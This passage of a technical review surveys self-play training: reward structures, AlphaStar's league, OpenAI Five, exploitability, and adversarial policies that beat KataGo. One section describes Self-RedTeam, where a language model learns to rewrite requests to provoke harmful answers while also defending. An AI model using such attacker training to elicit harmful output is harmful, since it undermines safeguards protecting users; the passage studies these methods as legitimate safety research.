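Both roles gain from a clear question with a useful answer, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The researchers report that training could continue more or less indefinitely with this change.

Each model's score is how often a judge preferred its answers to the original model's. The original model would score only about a third against itself, because the remaining comparisons would be ties and losses. Starting from the original model, self-play reached 40.1% in the zero-sum version and 40.6% in the version with the quality rating, close to the 40.9% from ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of training tasks. When self-play continued from the model that had already reached 40.9%, the zero-sum version fell to 40.0% and the version with the quality rating rose to 43.1%. The differences are small, but the zero-sum version scored lower in both comparisons.

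Other researchers have avoided a purely adversarial Challenger from the start. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, reward the Challenger most when the Solver's answers are evenly divided. The Solver answers each mathematics question ten times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct. If p is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's main reward is

$$1 - 2\,\lvert p - \tfrac12\rvert$$

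The Challenger's reward is 1 when p is 0.5, and 0.2 when p is 0.9 or 0.1. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.5 benefits the Challenger at the Solver's expense, so their interests are opposed on easy questions. Lowering p further, from 0.5 to 0.1, hurts both, so their interests are aligned on very hard questions.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a hint to achieve something similar. One model designs a training task in the form of a small program, writes a hint for it, and then acts as the solver, attempting the task with and without the hint. The designer's reward is the solver's score with the hint minus its score without it. The solver might score 1 both times on a trivial task and 0 both times on an impossible one, so neither earns the designer anything. If it scores 0.9 with the hint and 0.3 without it, the designer earns 0.6. The designer therefore benefits when the solver fails, but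 only on tasks the solver could have managed with some help.

### An attacker and a defender

Self-play for safety training can also give the two sides different tasks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to provoke a mistake, and the defender answers it. Each role reasons privately before it writes, and the other role receives only the finished text. Separate models then judge whether the request and the answer were harmful and whether the defender refused.

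The defender can fail by giving a harmful answer or by refusing a harmless request. Refusing harmless requests counts as a failure because a defender that refused everything would otherwise be hard to beat. The attacker's reward for these outcomes is the opposite of the defender's. The total rewards are not strictly opposed, however, because both roles also get reward for following the required format, and the attacker gets some for keeping the original purpose of the request, harmful or harmless.

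Liu and colleagues motivate the design with a theorem about an idealised zero-sum version of the game. A safe and helpful answer gets a positive score, an unsafe answer gets a negative score, and a plain refusal scores 0. The defender can guarantee at least 0 by always refusing, so its expected score at a Nash equilibrium is at least 0. If some request led to a score below 0, the attacker could do better by always using it, which would contradict the equilibrium. The defender's answer to every request must therefore score at least 0. The theorem applies only at an equilibrium, which training a real language model is not guaranteed to reach, and it assumes the judge's scores are correct.

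As in SPIRAL, the program must normalize each role's credits separately. It subtracts that role's average and divides by that role's standard deviation, so the role with more variable rewards does not dominate the update. Liu and colleagues found this critical for training one model on both roles' opposite rewards.

These systems range from complete opposition to partial cooperation:

| System | Rewards from the main task | Sum of the two sides' rewards |
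|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL and GameSmith | Strictly opposed | Always 0 |
| Hide-and-seek | Strictly opposed | 0, except when an agent leaves the play area |
| Language Self-Play, zero-sum version | Strictly opposed | 0 before the penalties for drift |
| Self-RedTeam | Strictly opposed | Depends on format and on keeping the request's purpose |
| Language Self-Play, full version | Partly opposed | Twice the quality rating, before the penalties for drift |
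| R-Zero | Opposed only on easier questions | Varies with difficulty |
| SPADE | Partly opposed | The solver's score with the hint |

### One model or two?

R-Zero normally trains two models, a Challenger and a Solver, which start as identical copies. Huang and colleagues also tried using one model for both roles. The table gives its average score on mathematics benchmarks and the accuracy of the majority answers used as correct answers in training. Before training, the score was about 42.6.

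| Training steps | Two models: score | Two models: answer accuracy | One model: score | One model: answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 30 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 45 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 60 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

The single model's score peaked at the first checkpoint, while the pair continued to improve until step 45. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model that answers its own questions becomes overconfident. If so, the Solver would tend to agree with itself on a wrong answer, and the program would reward it for repeating that answer.

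Inaccurate answers are probably not the whole explanation. The pair's score rose between steps 30 and 45, although the majority answers were only 48.8% accurate by step 45. The single model's score fell between steps 15 and 30, although its majority answers were almost as accurate, at 46.6%. Interference between the roles could account for some of the difference, since each round of Challenger training in the single model also changes the weights the Solver uses. The pair also has twice as many weights in total. The experiment does not separate these possibilities.

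Strict opposition cannot explain this result, because R-Zero's rewards are not strictly opposed. In hide-and-seek, where the rewards were almost perfectly opposed, agents with shared weights needed fewer games to learn than agents with separate weights. R-Zero's single model also had a problem that the hiders and seekers did not. The Solver's own majority vote determined which answers counted as correct, so the model could earn reward by giving the same wrong answer most of the time. In hide-and-seek, a hider that wrongly expected to be out of sight still received −1 when a seeker saw it.

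## What changes when many opponents have different weights?

In most of the training described so far, one set of weights plays every seat. AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II in 2019, instead consisted of twelve networks that learned at the same time, each with its own weights. Most of their training games were against some other network. AlphaStar's training is still often called self-play. Berner and colleagues, for example, list StarCraft II among the games in which earlier programs succeeded through self-play.

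### The twelve learners

A StarCraft player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained four networks for each race: a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. They first trained one network per race to imitate human games, then started all four from its weights. The four then diverged because each learned from its own games.

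From time to time, the program saved a copy of a learner as a frozen player. It created almost 900 of these players in 44 days. Together with the current learners, they made up the "league".

| Learner | Number | Opponents | When the program saves a copy | Return to the imitation weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents and frozen players | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
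| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents, current or past | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every save |
| League exploiter | 6 | Frozen players of every kind | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a quarter of saves |

All three kinds of learner receive the usual reward for a win, draw or loss, and exploiters get no bonus for exposing a weakness. A main exploiter becomes a specialist because it meets only main agents, so it is rewarded for a trick that beats them even if the trick would fail against anyone else. Besides the game's reward, main agents sometimes receive a reward for following a strategy sampled from human games, and every learner receives a penalty for straying from the imitation network.

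When a main exploiter beats a main agent, the two receive opposite rewards, as in self-play, but the win changes only the exploiter's weights. The main agent starts to learn from the exploit later, when a frozen copy of the exploiter joins the league and begins to beat it. If exploiters serve their purpose, winning should therefore become harder for them over time. The main exploiters' performance did decline during training, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust.

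### How a main agent gets its opponents

A main agent plays 35% of its games against current main agents, 50% against past players from the whole league, and 15% against past main exploiters and past main agents that it can no longer beat. If there are no opponents of this last kind, it plays that 15% against current main agents too.

Only some of the 35% is self-play in the narrow sense. Vinyals and colleagues use "self-play" for games between the latest main agents of all three races, so the Protoss main agent may play the Terran one, which has different weights. An open-source reimplementation, DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, picks one of the main agents and substitutes an older version if that agent is too strong. If AlphaStar chose evenly among the three, a main agent would play its own current weights in about 12% of its games.

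For the games against past players, the program could choose every player equally often, a method called fictitious self-play. But a main agent soon beats many of them nearly every time and learns little from doing so. AlphaStar instead uses prioritised fictitious self-play, which favours opponents that the learner loses to. If w is the learner's win rate against a frozen player B, the probability of choosing B is

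$$\Pr(B) = \frac{f(w_B)}{\sum_C f(w_C)}, \qquad f(w) = (1-w)^p$$

The sum is over all the candidates, and a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest ones. A second version, for main exploiters and for main agents that are struggling, uses f(w) = w(1 − w), which favours opponents of about the learner's own strength. The table shows how each rule would divide the games among four frozen players, with p set to 2 as in DI-engine's code:

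| Learner's win rate | Equal choice | Hardest first, (1 − w)² | Closest match, w(1 − w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 25% | 4% | 28% |
| 50% | 25% | 27% | 44% |
| 20% | 25% | 69% | 28% |

An opponent that always loses drops out of training, so the learner could forget how to beat it. To guard against this, the program keeps re-estimating the win rates, partly from separate evaluation games, and brings an old opponent back if the learner's win rate against it falls.

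*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar reason for prioritising some opponents over others. If all past versions are equally likely to be chosen as opponents, agents waste time on those that are too weak or too strong to teach them anything.

### An objective that stays in place

Suppose a learner with weights θ plays frozen opponents b₁, b₂ and so on, and meets opponent i in a fixed share qᵢ of its games. Its expected reward is

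$$J(\theta) = \sum_i q_i\, u(\theta, b_i)$$

J is an ordinary objective because changing θ changes only the learner. The policy gradient therefore follows the true slope of J, and J can rise. In self-play, the corresponding quantity, u(θ, θ), is zero for every θ. The frozen opponent still receives the opposite reward, but its weights don't change, so only the learner's reward enters the update.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a learner trains against a frozen policy that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The learner plays paper more and more often, and its average reward rises from 0 to 0.25, the payoff of always playing paper, and stays there. The training reward therefore measures the learner's progress, at least against this opponent.

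When the opponent is the learner's current self, the update can use the rewards from both sides, but each update also changes the opponent, so the objective moves. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) gives this moving objective as its reason for using a pool of saved versions. Its method draws one version at the start of each game, giving the newest a set probability and dividing the rest equally among the others.

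AlphaStar's opponents were not fixed for long either, since new players kept joining the league and the shares qᵢ changed with the win rates. The changing shares alone are less of a problem than they seem. If the estimated win rates are accurate and there are no draws, the average update under the hardest-first rule points in the direction

$$\sum_i (1-w_i)^p\,\nabla_\theta w_i \;=\; -\frac{1}{p+1}\,\nabla_\theta \sum_i (1-w_i)^{p+1}$$

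With p = 2, training therefore reduces the sum of the learner's cubed loss rates. That objective stays the same until a new player joins, even though the program keeps changing how often each opponent plays.

Cubing gives the worst results the most weight. Suppose policy A wins 50% of its games against each of two frozen players, while policy B wins 90% against one and 20% against the other. B has the higher average win rate, 55% to A's 50%. But B's cubed loss rates add up to 0.51 and A's to 0.25, so A does better under prioritised training. Vinyals and colleagues describe the rule as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result. They wanted this because a rare but effective exploit would barely affect an average over hundreds of players.

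### Playing the present and remembering the past

To compare ways of choosing opponents, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments using only main agents, which played Protoss against Protoss on one map. With only one race, "self-play" no longer included games against main agents of other races. They measured strength with an Elo rating against a fixed set of test players, and forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

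| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half prioritised past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Most of the strength came from playing the current self, which gave a rating about 250 points higher than playing only prioritised past versions. Adding past versions to self-play raised the rating by only 21 points, but it raised the lowest win rate against any past version from 46% to 71%. At 46%, the self-play agent typically lost to some earlier version more often than it won. This would not be alarming by itself, because a version saved a moment ago would also win about half its games, but the agents trained with past versions did much better on the same measure.

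A second set of experiments added the exploiters and measured each league as a whole by relative population performance. This is the expected result against another population when both sides use their equilibrium mixtures of players.

| League | Main agent's Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

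Exploiters appear to help a lot, but two details of the experiment may exaggerate their benefit. The test players included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, so a main agent trained with league exploiters had practised against that kind of opponent. The larger leagues may also have used more computation, since each learner in the full system had its own 16,000 simultaneous games and the smaller experiments may have worked the same way.

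Exploiters supplied most of the cyclic play in the full league. Among its Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three players beats the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million cycles included at least one exploiter. Only about 200 included main agents alone, and newer main agents consistently beat older ones. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later reported that giving exploiters explicit goals made them much better at finding weaknesses.

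### OpenAI Five's past versions

OpenAI Five comes much closer to plain self-play. In 80% of its training games, the latest weights controlled both teams, and in the other 20%, one team used an older version. Berner and colleagues included the older versions to prevent what they call strategy collapse, in which an agent forgets how to play against other opponents because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor.

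They gave each past version a quality score qᵢ and chose it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e raised to that score. Every ten iterations, the current version joined the pool with a score equal to the highest one there. If the current policy beat a past version, that version's score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i}$$

Here N is the number of past versions. With 100 equally likely versions, a defeat lowers a version's score by 0.01, which makes that version about 1% less likely to be chosen relative to the others. A version chosen only once in 1,000 games loses 0.1 per defeat. Dividing by pᵢ makes up for how rarely a version plays, so on average its score falls at a rate that depends only on the share of their games that the current policy wins.

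A past version's score did not change when it won. If the current policy forgot how to beat an old version with a low score, that version would be chosen more often only as other versions' scores fell. AlphaStar reacts faster, because a lower estimated win rate against an opponent immediately raises that opponent's share of games.

When OpenAI Five was improving quickly, its old versions soon had very low scores and it played mostly recent ones. When progress slowed, it played a wider range of versions.

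### Are pools of opponents still needed?

*Policy space response oracles* (PSRO) is a family of methods that repeatedly train a new policy against a mixture of the earlier ones and add it to the set. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) points out that as the set grows, a fixed number of training games leaves fewer games against each opponent, so the new policy may do badly against some of them.

A program can become very strong without a pool. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network for a strategy game in which two players expand across a mostly hidden map and try to capture each other's general. The same weights controlled both players throughout training, every update used both players' moves, and the reward depended only on winning or losing. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the program ranked first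 in all ten weekly standings of a two-month trial on the game's public ladder. It also beat the two highest-rated humans, by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

For play against people, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the program's weights over roughly the last thousand training iterations instead of the latest weights. After the first few thousand iterations, the averaged weights beat the latest ones at every checkpoint tested, by a mean of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. The researchers suggest that averaging preserves behaviour suited to opponents that the current policy no longer meets, and that it smooths out abrupt changes. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

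Straka and colleagues also did not test whether training against a pool of opponents would have improved their program further. Their program won 22 of 23 games against an earlier one that had trained with a population of three models, and its only loss was due to a connection failure. But the earlier program also had a different network and different rewards.

Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, compares the choices of opponent directly. Big 2 is a four-player card game in which the first to get rid of all their cards wins, so four equal players would each win 25% of games. The table gives the win rates of policies that trained on the same number of games and then played against three scripted opponents of one kind:

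| Opponents in training | Against random play | Against a simple script | Against a stronger script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Earlier checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| The stronger script only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Self-play did best even against the stronger script, which was the only opponent the last policy had trained against. Patwa suggests that a fixed script keeps leading the game into the same few situations, and that old checkpoints make mistakes the policy has already learned to exploit.

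The amount of training data may be another reason. In self-play, all four seats supplied moves to learn from, but only one seat did when the script played the other three. Each result comes from a single training run and 1,000 test games. Chance in the test games alone could account for the gap of 2.9 percentage points between self-play and checkpoints against the stronger script. The experiment is better evidence against training on one fixed opponent than against using a pool.

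Old versions should matter most in games with strong cycles. McDonald, Tsang and Kerr tested this in *FootsiesGym* (2026), using a simple fighting game where every attack has a counter. They trained five policies with each of four methods: two forms of ordinary policy gradient, a method that pulls the policy towards a running average of its own weights, and prioritised selection of opponents from past checkpoints. The policies trained against past checkpoints had a positive average score against those from each of the other methods.

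McDonald and colleagues then froze every final policy and trained new opponents to beat it. The policies trained with past checkpoints were not significantly harder to exploit than those from the ordinary policy gradient. The running-average method beat both forms of policy gradient in direct games, yet the new opponents exploited it the most. They tuned all four methods only lightly, and a trained opponent may miss weaknesses that a better one would find, so these results don't settle which method is hardest to exploit.

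## Does the trained policy serve the side it is playing?

A policy trained by self-play eventually has to play one side against another player, and its performance depends on the opponent. Researchers test such policies against themselves, earlier versions, opponents that learned in some other way, and opponents trained specifically to beat them. A program can beat its earlier versions and the best human players and still lose nearly every game to an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

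### Fifty per cent against itself

A policy breaks even against itself however well it plays, which makes a table from the SPIRAL project easy to misread. Liu and colleagues trained one model by self-play and another against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. They then recorded how often each model beat the opponent from its own training:

| Training step | Trained against Gemini: wins against Gemini | Trained by self-play: wins against itself |
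|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The middle column measures how well a model beats the one opponent it has practised against. The model learned something, but perhaps only how to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, which is how Liu and colleagues interpret the result.

The last column is labelled "vs Self (t-16)", which apparently means the version from 16 steps earlier. If so, the column measures at most how much the model improved in 16 steps, and it would stay near 50% whether the model was learning nothing or improving steadily. Suppose the model always beat the version from 16 steps earlier in 51.6% of games, the average of the three figures, and these gains added up as Elo ratings do. After 384 steps, it would beat the model it started from about 82% of the time. If the gains were cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, it might lose to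 that model instead.

The two columns therefore can't show which model plays better, which would require both to face the same opponents. Liu and colleagues did test their self-play model against an outside opponent, the larger Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its average win rate over six games, three of which it had never trained on, rose from 18.7% before self-play to 59.5% afterward. Some of this improvement may have been in very basic play, because the untrained model won fewer games of tic-tac-toe (17.5%) than a program choosing random moves (24.5%).

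A result against one outside opponent can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues trained another model only on a negotiation game and tested it on Pig Dice, which it had not seen. It won 98.6% of its games against Gemini, but only 1.1% against models trained on tic-tac-toe or Kuhn poker.

### What an equilibrium policy guarantees

Since results vary so much with the opponent, it is useful to know what a policy can expect against the worst possible one. For a policy π in seat i of a two-player game, this guarantee is

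$$g_i(\pi) = \min_b V_i(\pi, b)$$

where V is the expected reward in that seat and b is the opponent's policy. In a zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium policy has the highest guarantee that any policy can have, and it equals the value of the game for that seat. At equilibrium the opponent is already playing a best response, so no other strategy would earn it more. Because the rewards are opposed, no other strategy would leave the equilibrium policy with less.

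An equilibrium policy serves whichever side it plays, but its guaranteed expected payoff may be low if that side is at a disadvantage. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues calculated the values of several games, including phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex, in which players cannot see each other's moves. In hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board, which has nine cells here. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

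| Game | Best guarantee moving first | Best guarantee moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Dark hex | 1 | −1 |

In dark hex, the first player can always win, so the second player can guarantee no more than −1, the reward for losing. Every policy guarantees at least that, so a policy could have zero exploitability and still play so carelessly as the second player that it loses to beginners.

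Averaging over the seats can also hide a weakness in one of them. A policy with an average exploitability of 0.1 might play one seat perfectly and fall 0.2 short of the game's value in the other.

An equilibrium policy does not generally earn the most against a weak opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors averages 0, while always playing paper averages 1. But an opponent who noticed could switch to scissors and win every game, so always playing paper gives up the equilibrium policy's guarantee of averaging at least 0. In other games, an equilibrium policy profits from some mistakes. In Kuhn poker, it sometimes bluffs with a jack and wins the pot if the opponent folds a king. Rudolph and colleagues note that in complex games, a policy with low exploitability tends to beat its opponents reliably in practice.

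### Thousands of games against people

Calculating exploitability exactly is impractical for a game like Dota 2, so OpenAI let the public look for weaknesses. On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. Berner and colleagues did not consider the win proof that OpenAI Five could handle everything human players might try. OpenAI therefore let anyone play against it online from April 18 to 21, partly to see whether unusual strategies could beat it consistently.

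In those four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Of its 7,215 wins, 3,140 came when the human players abandoned the game, often because they were losing. It won 99.0% of the other 4,117 games. This is strong evidence that the policy served its own team well against a wide range of people, at least under OpenAI's restrictions, which included allowing only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

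The Generals.io program's strongest opponents had more time to adapt. Straka and colleagues kept its weights fixed throughout its trial on the public ladder, where it won 946 of 1,147 rated games. Its win rate was 88.4% against people rated below 80 and 69.6% against those rated 100 or more. It beat two top players, including the one the community regards as the best ever, who had 256 games to find a weakness.

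People may still overlook a weakness that a training procedure would find. The Go program KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals practised against it and used it to analyse their games. Its most serious known weakness was discovered only when researchers trained a program to beat it.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program, and it learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo's best network and trained an adversary against it. They could run the network on any position but could not see its weights. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it won often enough.

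The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second adversary against the patched program. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The table shows how often this adversary beat the original program, which lacks the rule about passing. A visit is one simulation in KataGo's search.

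| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two rows come from only 50 games each, so the true figure for ten million visits could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%.

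If the players receive their colours at random, the value of Go is zero, and losing 97.3% of games means an exploitability of at least about 0.95. A program that beats every human professional is therefore almost as exploitable as a policy that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, which has the maximum exploitability of 1.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, but the adversary loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Humans can also use its strategy without help from a computer. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same player also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

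### Three attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 of its games against a network from May 2023, even when that network used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network when that network used 4,096 visits.

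Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the second, they alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods, and they suspected that this might make large rings hard to recognise. They trained the transformer from scratch through self-play, and estimate that it reaches the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

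They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defence | Attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
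| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In a different attack, the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo's input marks the moves this rule forbids, and the sacrifice would not have helped even without the rule.

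All the other attacks in the table are variations on the ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online article about the research, KataGo's developer confirmed this for the new adversary in the second defence and for the attack on the transformer. The variations differ in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. Human players find them all about equally easy to defend against, but a network that has learned to stop one may still lose to another.

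The defences made KataGo harder to beat. After nine rounds, it defeated every adversary from the earlier rounds, and the new adversary won 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, compared with 97.3% for the original adversary against the undefended network at the same level of search. But attacking still took less computation than defending. The new adversary used less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, and the ninth-round adversary used 26%.

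The newest network in these tests, from May 2024, lost more than half its games even with 65,536 visits per move, far more search than it needs for superhuman play. These results don't show how well KataGo's 2026 networks would resist a newly trained adversary.

### A bad forecast or the wrong goal?

The game records suggest that KataGo lost because it misjudges a kind of position it rarely met in training. The losses need not mean that self-play failed to train it to win for the side it was playing.

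For most of a typical game against the ring adversary, KataGo's network forecasts a win with more than 99% confidence. The forecast often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. KataGo's search favours moves with a high forecast for the player making them, so it was choosing moves that would have won if the forecasts had been right. More search lowered the adversary's win rate from 97.3% with 4,096 visits to 72% with ten million. More search would probably not help a program that did not tend to favour its own side.

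In the first defence, the developer kept the same reward for winning and changed only the starting positions of a small share of the games. This was enough to defeat the original adversary, so KataGo had not needed a different reward. Wang and colleagues also compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. The network's internal numbers were similar for both positions until the 26th layer, where a few groups of them diverged sharply. Training on attack positions changed those same groups similarly. This suggests a specific fault in how the network evaluates rings.

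Self-play may explain why the fault lasted so long. If both copies of a network wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack one, so their games may never produce the losses that would correct the error. Tseng and colleagues similarly argue that playing an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. Their transformer result makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause, but they trained the transformer by self-play too, so their experiments cannot separate the effects of self-play from those of neural networks in general.

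The losses can be explained as a failure of generalisation, in which what a network has learned works badly in unfamiliar cases, but they still count against the policy. KataGo's policy plays extremely well for its side in the kinds of position that self-play produces, but an opponent who can steer the game into other kinds of position can make it lose.

### When players hide information

In Go, both players see the whole board, so there is always a move that is best whatever the opponent is planning. In poker, a player who always bet with strong cards and never with weak ones would reveal the strength of their hand, so a good policy has to randomise. In such games, ordinary self-play can cycle around the equilibrium, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Rudolph and colleagues note that it can even produce policies that are as exploitable as possible.

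For years, researchers therefore preferred methods proven to approach an equilibrium. One of these, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), keeps regret low separately in each situation a player could recognise, such as holding a jack and facing a bet, so the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues mention CFR as a possible alternative to KataGo's training because a program that used it beat professional poker players.

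Adapting such methods to neural networks has been difficult, and Rudolph and colleagues suspected that researchers had given up on simpler policy gradient methods too soon. They wrote software that calculates exact exploitability for five games with millions of distinguishable situations, including the three in the table of guarantees. They then compared three general-purpose policy gradient methods with four methods designed for games with hidden information, including PSRO, a version of CFR, and R-NaD, the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash.

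Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and game, then ran the best five again from ten new random starts. Over 7,000 training runs, none of the four specialised methods outperformed the policy gradient methods, and most did clearly worse. The researchers acknowledge the comparison's limits. Four of the five games are quite similar, dozens of newer variants of the specialised methods exist, and every run stopped after 10 million steps, when exploitability was probably still falling.

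The successful methods were not the bare policy gradient, either. All three reward the policy for staying somewhat random and limit how far each update can move it. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, makes both parts explicit:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\textstyle\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\Big]$$

Here q(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the current policy, and KL measures how different two policies are. The first term favours actions with a high expected payoff. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed reference ρ, often one that chooses at random, and the third keeps it close to the current policy. The number α controls the strength of the pull, and η controls the size of the step.

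In rock-paper-scissors, the policy that plays rock half the time has an exploitability of 0.25. With a uniformly random reference, α = 0.5 and η = 0.4, eight updates from that policy reduce exploitability to 0.06. Without the pull toward the reference (α = 0), exploitability is still 0.23 after eight updates, and the policy keeps circling.

Rock-paper-scissors is an unusually favorable test of the method because the random reference policy is also the equilibrium. In most games it is not, so the pull toward the reference has to weaken as training goes on.

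### From DeepNash to Ataraxos

Stratego is a much larger test of the same idea. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's identity stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, so the methods that worked for poker are impractical for Stratego.

Zhang and colleagues report that DeepNash, which DeepMind described in 2022, ranked third among the players on Gravon, a Stratego website. That ranking probably overstates its strength. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who introduce a rival program in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program. The opponents therefore had no reason to look for weaknesses that it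 would repeat from game to game. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

The rival program, Ataraxos, uses a policy gradient with the same two restraints. Early in training, it takes large steps with a strong pull towards random play, and both shrink as training continues. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the pull too quickly, the policy improved fast at first but soon randomised too little, which often made it easy to exploit. Training took 163 million games and cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost at least $3 million.

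Ataraxos also searches before each move, and the search assumes that the opponent plays as Ataraxos does. It guesses the opponent's hidden pieces with a network trained on its own games, then plays out each candidate move using its own policy for both sides. To limit the damage if the opponent plays differently, a penalty keeps the chosen move close to what the trained policy would have played. Search raised the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218 with the penalty, but lowered it to 1,733 without the penalty. Sokota and colleagues explain that the unpenalized search relies too heavily on quirks of the program's own network that other opponents do not share.

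Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt and had three weeks to study it between games. He was paid a $1,000 fee, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

Niemeijer had even longer to adapt to a version for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces per side. He first played 50 games against its policy without search, winning 21, losing 26 and drawing 3. He then played 50 more against the same policy with search and won only 14, although he already knew how the program tended to arrange its pieces.

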